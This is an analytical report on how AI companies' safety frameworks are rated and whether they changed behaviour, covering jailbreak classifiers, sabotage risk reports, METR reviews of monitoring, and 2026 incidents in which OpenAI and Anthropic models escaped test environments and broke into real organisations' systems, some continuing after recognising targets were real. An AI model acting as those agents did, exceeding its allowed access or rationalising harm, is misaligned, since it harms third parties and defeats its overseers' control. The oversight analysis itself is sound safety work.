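The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. For the summer edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June. They used 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from tests of dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. They also surveyed the companies, and five responded.

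Seven experts then graded the evidence. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj are machine learning researchers. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur leads the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

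| Company | SaferAI total | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F (0.47) |
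| Mistral | No framework | F | F (0.33) |

No company got an overall grade above C+. (The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The cut-off for a C+ is 2.3, so the C is consistent with the other grades.)

For safety frameworks, the reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed thresholds, a named officer in charge and outside reviews of its Risk Reports, though one thought its retreat from pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for tying its security to recognised levels, but criticised it for not making clear who has authority to decide. They thought Meta had modelled threats well, but had given its board no power over releases. They considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because xAI had not said who would act on them.

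The two ratings agree on the top two companies, but this is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be. For this domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did all the grading. If SaferAI overlooked something important, the reviewers could easily have overlooked it too.

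The grade also reflects things other than the framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, yet each got a D-, one step below xAI, which has one. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. That is sensible, but readers can't tell from the grade alone whether a company has a weak framework or none.

### A good score for a policy nobody follows

SaferAI's raters acknowledged that they might overrate a company that makes detailed commitments and ignores them, and underrate one with good practices that it doesn't write down. They gave the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

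The scores for culture show how much a framework's text can differ from a company's practice. SaferAI assessed leadership commitment, risk culture and openness to whistleblowers from the text of each framework. For leadership commitment, it looked for language that makes the commitment clear. On the three criteria combined, xAI scored 58%, the second highest of the twelve companies, while OpenAI scored 15%. But the reviewers for the AI Safety Index, who looked at wider evidence, found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

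Smaller developers may find it especially easy to promise a lot. On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for the frequency of its tests. The leading developers may have something to learn from Naver, but Stelling and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a company far from the frontier is under less pressure to do what it has promised.

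The AI Safety Index partly avoids this problem because it also grades risk assessment, which covers the tests that companies have run rather than the tests they have promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, even though Anthropic led on frameworks. This suggests that a grade for the framework is a poor substitute for a grade for the testing. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's better text makes no difference, since a letter grade is coarse and risk assessment is only some of what a framework is for.

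Even then, the reviewers depend on what companies disclose. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that runs weak tests and describes them at length could get a better rating than one that runs strong tests and publishes little.

### Vague promises and precise ones

SaferAI has good reason to prefer precise commitments. If a company promises to take "appropriate" measures, an outsider can't predict what it will do or show afterwards that it failed. But the more exactly a company describes a step, the easier it is for staff to complete that step and do nothing more. The commitments below, all from frameworks that SaferAI scored, illustrate this problem.

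| Commitment | What outsiders can check | How a company could keep it without dealing with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system that poses a serious risk | Nothing | Do nothing |
| Anthropic will run full tests after a fourfold rise in compute or six months of improvements | The dates, if it publishes them | Run weak tests on time |
| Amazon protects its systems with named encryption standards | Nearly everything, with an audit | Encrypt the data but let too many people unlock it |
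| Anthropic will state in advance what evidence would show that the risk from a deployed model is still acceptable | Whether that evidence appeared, if it publishes both | Choose evidence that is bound to appear |

SaferAI would like companies to set measurable standards for safeguards, for example that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed. It gave no company more than 10% for this. But a company that also chooses which jailbreaks to try can meet the standard by choosing easy ones. Even so, critics can cite a published number when a company misses it, as they did when one of xAI's models exceeded the company's limit on lying.

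Stelling and colleagues say that how precise a framework's language should be depends on its purpose. Vague language leaves useful room to change course if the framework is meant to help a company learn how to manage new risks, but it defeats the purpose if regulators and the public are meant to hold the company to it. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to learning. Under SB 53, though, a company that follows SaferAI's advice to make its promises more exact raises its score but also increases the number of ways it could break the law.

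The last commitment in the table is probably the best compromise. Anthropic has to commit itself before it sees the evidence, which makes a bad result harder to explain away, but people who know the model decide what to look for. A careless team could still defeat the purpose by choosing undemanding evidence, though an expert who read the choice would have a fair chance of noticing. The same expert could learn almost nothing about the quality of a test from its date.

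### Agreement, weights and the raters themselves

Neither organisation has published enough to show how much the scores would change if different people did the rating. SaferAI's raters revised their scores until few disagreements remained, so readers can't tell from the final figures how often two raters first read the same passage differently. Some figures also differ between the main text and the appendix. OpenAI's governance score, for example, is 35% in one and 39% in the other. In the appendix, Google DeepMind is also praised for naming councils that, according to the main text, it had stopped naming. These inconsistencies are probably left over from earlier drafts and don't change the overall finding that scores are low, but they are a good reason to ignore a one-point lead.

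The Future of Life Institute publishes average grades but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. An A and an F average to a C, the same as two Cs. Small changes could also move a company across a grade boundary. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, each company would have received 42 grades, and raising three of OpenAI's by one step would have lifted its overall grade to a C+.

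The choice of weights matters even more. SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight, and Anthropic owes its lead to governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Without governance the order reverses:

Anthropic: (26 + 21 + 41) ÷ 3 ≈ 29%

OpenAI: (32 + 28 + 38) ÷ 3 ≈ 33%

No set of weights is obviously correct, but a more basic flaw of averages is that they let a company offset a fatal weakness with strengths elsewhere. GovAI's researchers imagined a framework with an F on both criteria for effectiveness and an A on the other five. It would be clear, well staffed and open to outsiders, but it wouldn't keep anyone safe. If an A counts as 5 and an F as 0, its average is about 3.6, between a B and a C. The researchers advised against a single overall grade for this reason. If someone had to produce one, they suggested multiplying the scores for the three categories, so that a zero for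 effectiveness would make the overall grade zero.

The raters also have their own positions. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third in its ratings. SaferAI's criteria come from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, so a high score partly measures how closely a company follows SaferAI's idea of risk management. The AI Safety Index's information-sharing domain gives companies credit for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. That indicator affects the overall grade but not the grade for frameworks. One of the index's seven reviewers leads Encode, whose lawyer publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

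None of this shows the grades are biased, and the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. People who know enough to grade a framework will usually have opinions about AI companies. But readers can use SaferAI's published reasons to judge whether those opinions affected a score, which they can't do with confidential grades.

### What would a rating need in order to detect judgment?

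A criterion can help distinguish judgment from box-ticking only if careful companies meet it more often than box-tickers do. A statement that leadership takes risk seriously fails this test, since either kind of company can easily write one. A well-paid risk officer with a staff is somewhat better evidence, because it costs money. A documented case of that officer delaying a release over the objections of people who wanted to sell the model would be better still. Raters could give more weight to criteria that are hard to fake, but they would find few of them if they looked only at frameworks.

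Raters would also need to look at decisions. They could take a sample of a company's recent releases, including some where the evidence was unclear, and ask who objected, what happened to the objection, and what test result would have stopped the release. Interviewing staff separately would help show whether the written reasons for a release were the real ones. This is close to the audit that *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* describes, in which experts see confidential information, interview key people and watch safety tests.

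Forecasts, which version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework already called for informally, would give raters something more objective to score. If a company makes twenty forecasts that each give a 10% chance of a model crossing some capability level, about two of those crossings should happen. If eight happen, the company has been underestimating its models, however well it followed its procedures. Twenty forecasts are too few for fine distinctions. A company could also make only safe predictions, but raters could reduce that problem by choosing the questions.

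Several raters should score each case separately before they discuss it, and publish both their first and final scores. GovAI's researchers suggest a version of this called a Delphi study, in which experts grade alone, read each other's anonymous reasons, meet, and then revise their grades. They warn that participants may shift towards the most prominent expert's view instead of the best argument. Readers could see such shifts by comparing the first and final scores.

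The main obstacle is access to confidential records. An auditor who sees them will probably have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and depend on the company's cooperation. The company could then keep an unfavourable finding private, and none of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored contains a promise not to.

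## Have the frameworks changed what companies do?

A rater who reads only public documents can't tell whether a framework changes anything inside a company. Insiders can sometimes tell, and a few decisions are visible from outside. There is good evidence that companies have done real safety work while they had frameworks. It is harder to show that they did it because of the frameworks, since worried staff, competitors or an obvious danger might have led them to do the same. Judging each case therefore requires comparing it with what would probably have happened without the framework, which always involves some guesswork.

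### The defences against jailbreaks

The strongest case is Anthropic's protection against people who try to jailbreak its models for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something very much like its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's researchers gave priority to the classifiers that screen conversations largely because the policy had created pressure to resist jailbreaks. But Karnofsky thinks the policy helped more by coordinating staff across the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partners selling the models on other platforms ran the same classifiers. These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed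 about what was dangerous. Because of the policy, everyone knew that the leadership wanted the models protected and that their colleagues knew it too. Otherwise, Karnofsky thinks, only some teams would have made the work a priority, and the protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right.

The dates fit this account. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for four layers of defence: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution seven months later, so it did not improvise the defences for one release.

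This testimony comes from an insider with reason to think the Responsible Scaling Policy mattered. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic's policy has been the main focus of his job there since January 2025. But he also admits to being quite unsure whether the jailbreak defences were worth the effort, which someone merely promoting the policy would probably have left out.

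Commercial interest is unlikely to explain these defences. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's claim that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this against the company when selling their own models. It is more plausible that Anthropic's leaders and staff would have wanted the defences anyway. Amodei also says that recruitment creates pressure, because people who join Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in it. Either the wishes of leaders and staff or the pressure from recruitment could have produced some classifiers without a framework. The framework's distinctive contribution was probably to get so many departments to do their part.

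It is less clear which feature of the framework had this effect. Karnofsky thinks it worked mainly because it set a public goal that the leadership supported. But at the time, the policy also barred Anthropic from deploying a sufficiently dangerous model without the safeguards. Anthropic built the safeguards with both the goal and the restriction in place, so its success can't show that the goal alone would have been enough.

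### Security, where staff disagreed about the goal

The policy's effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky thinks it was good that Anthropic expanded its security work faster, but is less sure about the emphasis on protecting model weights and limiting outgoing data.

Part of the trouble was confusion over whether the ASL-3 standard covered sophisticated insiders. People working towards the same "ASL-3 security" could disagree about whether the limit on outgoing data fell far short of the standard or exceeded it.

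Making a goal common knowledge helps only if people have the same goal in mind. Staff could try a jailbreak and see whether it worked, but they had no equally simple way to see whether a determined insider could steal the weights. The framework clearly changed how Anthropic spent its effort on security, but even Karnofsky isn't sure the change was for the best.

### Having to explain the next change

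Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards is a good example of paperwork that helped. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that gathering the information in one place made it much easier to see the weakest points and the parts of the safety argument that mattered most.

Because of the report, staff also habitually ask how they would explain a looser safeguard in the next update. This habit depends on staff expecting the company to publish another update and include the change in it. Karnofsky has often heard colleagues raise this question but gives no figures for how many changes they dropped as a result. Still, the report gave staff who wanted to loosen a safeguard one more objection to answer.

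### Sabotage reports that the policy did not require

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the work people gave it. Anthropic's policy did not require the report, because the company had determined that Opus 4 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic (2025) called it "not currently load-bearing" under the policy. The report describes itself as practice for obligations that might come later. Karnofsky was one of its four main writers.

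The exercise seems to have affected the company's work as well as the document. Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the document and working with two review teams led them to revise their threat models substantially, and supported changes to training meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They don't say how large these changes were, but a company that only wanted a finished report would not have needed to make them.

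Anthropic later went further and promised to write such reports for more capable models. In the report on Opus 4.6, it noted that it had committed to making each report meet the AI R&D-4 standard, as though the models had crossed that threshold.

It is less clear whether the Opus 4.6 sabotage report affected the decision to release the model. Anthropic published the report on 10 February 2026, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model was already out by 6 February, when the company first corrected it. Executives may have seen a draft of the report before the release. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

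Without the framework, Anthropic would probably not have written these reports in this form, because the framework supplied the idea of a written case and the standard for it. The reports also influenced the framework. Bowman and colleagues called their document a "risk report" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it was below a predetermined level. Four months later, Anthropic made Risk Reports of this kind a central part of version 3.0 of the framework.

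### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners after finding that the model had a dangerous ability. Anthropic said its safety framework was not the reason, writing in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Anthropic wanted defenders to have Mythos Preview first because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. In the company's tests, it found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Yet Anthropic had dropped its commitment to test for cyber operations when version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February, the same day it made an early version of the model available to staff. The timing may be a coincidence, since the company had been working on the new policy for about a year. Anthropic concluded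 that the risk of catastrophe from the dangers the policy still covered remained low. It expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

So Anthropic restricted the model because of a separate judgment, and it could have made the model generally available without breaking its framework. The policy is meant for the very worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and a defender could reply that the company deals with smaller dangers in other ways. But a model that can break into every major operating system is close enough to that scope to make the omission hard to defend.

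The framework may have had an indirect influence. Anthropic held the model back until it had suitable safeguards, which follows the reasoning behind an if-then commitment, and this may have seemed natural to staff who had worked under such a policy for years. In June the company released two versions of a new model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

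Companies can also make this kind of decision without a framework. In 2019, four years before the first framework, OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 because it did not know what effects a release would have. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, considers that caution reasonable at the time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger, so it would plausibly have restricted Mythos Preview even without a policy.

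The restriction probably shrank Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Constantin quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting from February to June. Amodei gave the estimate while defending the company against a critic, and outsiders can't check it. But in October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the lead was indeed temporary.

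Before letting staff use this model widely, Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review, which it had never done before, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. By August its Risk Report had a section on reviews before internal deployment, which suggests that the precaution had become a regular procedure. The first review lasted only a day, however, and in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) Anthropic admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the model's development. It did not think they posed significant risks with this model, but said the same standard would be insufficient for more capable ones.

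### Similar decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's handling of Astra is better evidence that a framework can directly affect a decision, because OpenAI's framework does cover cyberattacks. The company restricted internal work on the model within a day of concluding that it might be Critical, which suggests that the threshold mattered. But OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, so the company had good reason to be stricter with a stronger model even without the framework.

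Google DeepMind, like Anthropic and OpenAI, added safeguards when it could not rule out that its new models might help someone make a biological weapon. All three companies had frameworks and could see what the others were doing, so their actions don't show what a similar company would have done without a framework. Google DeepMind may have been acting on its own thresholds, keeping up with its competitors, or both. Karnofsky's account is only about Anthropic, so it doesn't show which.

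### The Roadmap as a live test

Since February 2026, Anthropic has been testing whether public goals can change its behaviour without the threat of a pause. Anthropic (2026) hopes its Frontier Safety Roadmap will be a "forcing function" for work that needs many departments, and believes its old policy played that role for the ASL-3 safeguards.

One of Anthropic's early successes was not much of a test. On 19 February the company set a goal of launching "moonshot" security projects, meaning ambitious research into protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. It declared the goal met six weeks later, on 2 April. Under the original wording, given in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company had to have "selected and begun" one to three projects and set further goals for each.

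A company can meet a goal of starting work by choosing a project, assigning people to it and writing a plan, without making its model weights any harder to steal. To meet a goal of reducing risk, it has to change something beyond the plan, such as blocking an attack that used to succeed. Building a prototype falls between the two, because it can show whether a protection would work before anyone relies on it. Starting work is necessary, and it is a reasonable first goal for research that may fail, but it is little evidence that the company is safer.

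Anthropic has made more progress since then. One project was to find out what working under extreme security would be like, including on networks cut off from the outside. The first phase, an inventory of what this would require with a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. Ten days before that, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. This looks like good judgment, given Karnofsky's complaint that the old policy had distracted from such improvements. In October Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had made the inventory, begun to put the controls into production, and built test environments to measure how much the restrictions would slow people down. It had not focused on the physical security in the original plan.

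The other project was a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, so that an attacker could not secretly alter the model. Anthropic built a working prototype and extended part of the system to all its internal model traffic, where it has caught one harmless glitch. This is real protection in daily use, though Anthropic has not said how well it would stand up to an attack.

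The table shows the first five goals that Anthropic closed.

| Goal | What the company had to do | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security research | Select and begin one to three projects | Met in April |
| Data retention | Write an internal report | Met in March, with no new goal afterwards |
| Government policy | Develop and share proposals | Met, according to Anthropic, by 8 July, a week after the target date |
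| Attacks on its own safeguards | Find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together | Met almost three months early |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Check training data, assess alignment and thoroughly challenge its own safety arguments | Retired, with the last part incomplete |

Anthropic could meet three of its four successful goals by starting or writing something. The fourth, on attacking its own safeguards, required a measured result. The company ran its automated system on eight questions from its bounty programme against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human participants took weeks or months.

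This is a substantial achievement in finding weaknesses, but the risk falls only when Anthropic fixes them. An outsider who built a similar system might find the same jailbreaks just as quickly. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison used only the classifiers for biological weapons.

The goal on Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, is harder to grade. Anthropic admitted that it had not challenged its safety arguments as extensively as it had intended. It had also stopped routinely using a new check on its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Dropping a check that adds nothing is evidence against box-ticking, but this one was designed to find problems that Claude itself could detect, so other problems may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic marked the whole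 goal as "retired" rather than partly missed and did not immediately replace it, which left the Roadmap without a dated goal for alignment.

Anthropic also decided that it did not need another public goal on data retention, because "other internal processes" would keep the work moving. If so, some of the company's safety work doesn't depend on the Roadmap, and an outsider can't assume that progress on a listed goal happened because the goal was listed.

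Anthropic's upcoming deadlines will better test whether frameworks change what companies do. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have a system that can investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human help, and comprehensive records of its critical AI development work that AI can search for signs of sabotage. By July it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements. One of its new policy goals is much easier to meet, because the company can either publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

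Anthropic will grade all of these itself, and it has redacted parts of the public Roadmap. But every full-time employee can read the full version, and a few colleagues who know the work would be enough to make a generous grade awkward.

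## Did the companies' risk assessments hold up against outside reviewers and events?

Anthropic grades its own Roadmap, but in 2026 it also let METR judge whether its claims about risk were right. METR usually agreed that the risk was low but found Anthropic's argument for that conclusion weak. In July, the public learned that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations' computers during safety tests. Both companies had to explain why their assessments had not prepared them for this.

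### Low risk, but mainly because of limited ability

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in the company's previous rating. Anthropic based the new rating on claims that its models were unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

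METR gave its opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

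The reason for the low rating matters because abilities grow. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of trying to do serious harm and a 1% chance of being able to, and that the safeguards fail half the time:

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

If a later model has a 20% chance of being able to do the harm and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1%. If the safeguards failed only one time in a hundred, the risk from that later model would be 0.02%, lower than the risk from the earlier, weaker model. METR thinks the low rating came mostly from the estimate of the model's ability, and Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

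METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, but could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model was roughly in line with the existing trend and probably couldn't run frontier research projects lasting several weeks by itself. But it wanted more time, tests and information from Anthropic before it could be confident. Software skill is also only part of what a model would need to cause harm unnoticed.

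Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the Risk Report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since an example of what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. But the omission gave readers too favourable an impression of a safeguard Anthropic was relying on. The public version did contain some embarrassing admissions, including a case, listed in Mowshowitz's commentary, in which agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

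METR's review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal report, so the reviewers did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it. To its credit, it did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's feedback. However, the public would probably never learn of a review that a company had vetoed.

METR had made a similar complaint in May about the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that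 matters more when the sample is small. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published a second review that took them into account.

If a company reaches a correct conclusion that its evidence doesn't support, it either was lucky or had better grounds that it didn't write down. Outsiders can't tell which, so they have little reason to trust its next conclusion.

### How fast was AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

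METR's November work was much more thorough. Anthropic gave it forecasts, interviews with staff, and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The reviewers thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research.

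On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) applied this evidence to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration, less than a factor of two, was too low, and that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

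This doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's interval for the speed-up ran from about 1.3 to 3, so a figure below two is well within it. The threshold also requires more than a measured doubling. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff had not expected such a large acceleration, so Anthropic was not alone in underestimating it.

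Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further than METR did and reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material. Cotra also explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. It requires progress in algorithms to run perhaps two to three times as fast, and extra labour alone can't easily achieve that, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour:

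twice the progress needs 2² = 4 times the labour

three times the progress needs 3² = 9 times the labour

Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI was multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff estimated about twelve, though METR's earlier objections to staff surveys also apply to that number. If Cotra is roughly right, a company with an estimate slightly below a factor of two already depends heavily on AI for its research, so whether the estimate falls just above or just below the threshold matters less than it seems.

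Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the details could speed up other developers, which is a fair reason for safety as well as for business. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Outsiders therefore know they are missing the best evidence, but have to trust METR about what it shows. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted review to none, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

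Anthropic's most important response was to declare, five days after METR published its review, that it had met the threshold. It had already told investors that this might be imminent, but it had presumably seen METR's findings by then, because it had the right to redact the review. The review may have changed the company's mind, or its own forecasts may have already suggested the same conclusion. Anthropic moved from a reassuring estimate to an unwelcome one within three months, which a company that merely wanted a finished Risk Report would have had little reason to do.

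### OpenAI's early warnings

The Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI had wrongly assumed the test environment would contain its models. OpenAI already knew the models were dangerous, since it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company's first description of the attack as "an unprecedented cyber incident". It had plenty of warning, however, as the later technical report from OpenAI makes clear:

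- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and exchange messages with other agents.
- On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, heavy use by agents made an internal service unavailable. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began fixing the weaknesses.
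- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- On 8 July, agents began reaching the internet by another route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems. It linked this to the attack the next day.

The discovery in July came 22 days after the June alert. The response of 27 June comes close to the definition of box-ticking. The monitor worked, and staff investigated and correctly identified the cause. But after learning that an AI agent was probing systems outside its task, they treated the explanation as a reason to carry on. A hacking test produces a lot of hacking activity, so responders may have found it hard to tell which activity was outside the exercise.

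OpenAI responded better in early July, when it dealt with the weakness it had found and reported it to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other, so the company fixed one route and restarted the tests without knowing how the agents had worked together. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

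Besides the damage to Hugging Face, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test, a model from the same family as Astra used material left behind by earlier agents to give itself such access. OpenAI had said that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. That may be true, but the statement left out how a closely related model had behaved inside the company.

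The disputed safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex were meant to prevent events like these. The attack came from later models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex. But five months after OpenAI had recognised the danger in that model's system card, OpenAI's test environment still lacked controls that could stop the attack. OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

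OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model rated High or uses it internally on a large scale. Tests of an unreleased model with deliberately reduced safeguards don't fit either category well, so it is unclear whether the framework covers them. Good elicitation requires such tests, though, and the more thoroughly a company does it, the more it depends on its test environment.

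OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour. METR has since published its investigation. OpenAI also promised stricter isolation, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning and a centralised process for responding to incidents. The centralised process is the most relevant to what happened in June, when the people who saw the warning were apparently not the ones who needed it.

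David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns …* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's criticism carries weight because he knew better than almost anyone how the company's published assessments compared with what happened inside it. But "broken" is a broad word from a departing employee, and it doesn't identify any particular report as misleading. OpenAI's pauses over Astra partly support its reply, though the longest-lasting changes came after the attack on Hugging Face.

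### Anthropic's models in real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

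The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 worked out early that its action would be a real attack if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

At first Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said much the same in a letter to Congress, though Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it later walked this back. Dario Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment failures alongside the operational one. These were motivated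 reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing what suits its task, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal.

Anthropic deserves credit for changing its view after a month of investigation, but it had less excuse for its first view than a company new to these problems would have had. It says it had already described both failures in earlier system cards, so its assessments had found the relevant tendencies before the incidents came to light. Yet it was still relying mainly on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, to stop a model from acting on them.

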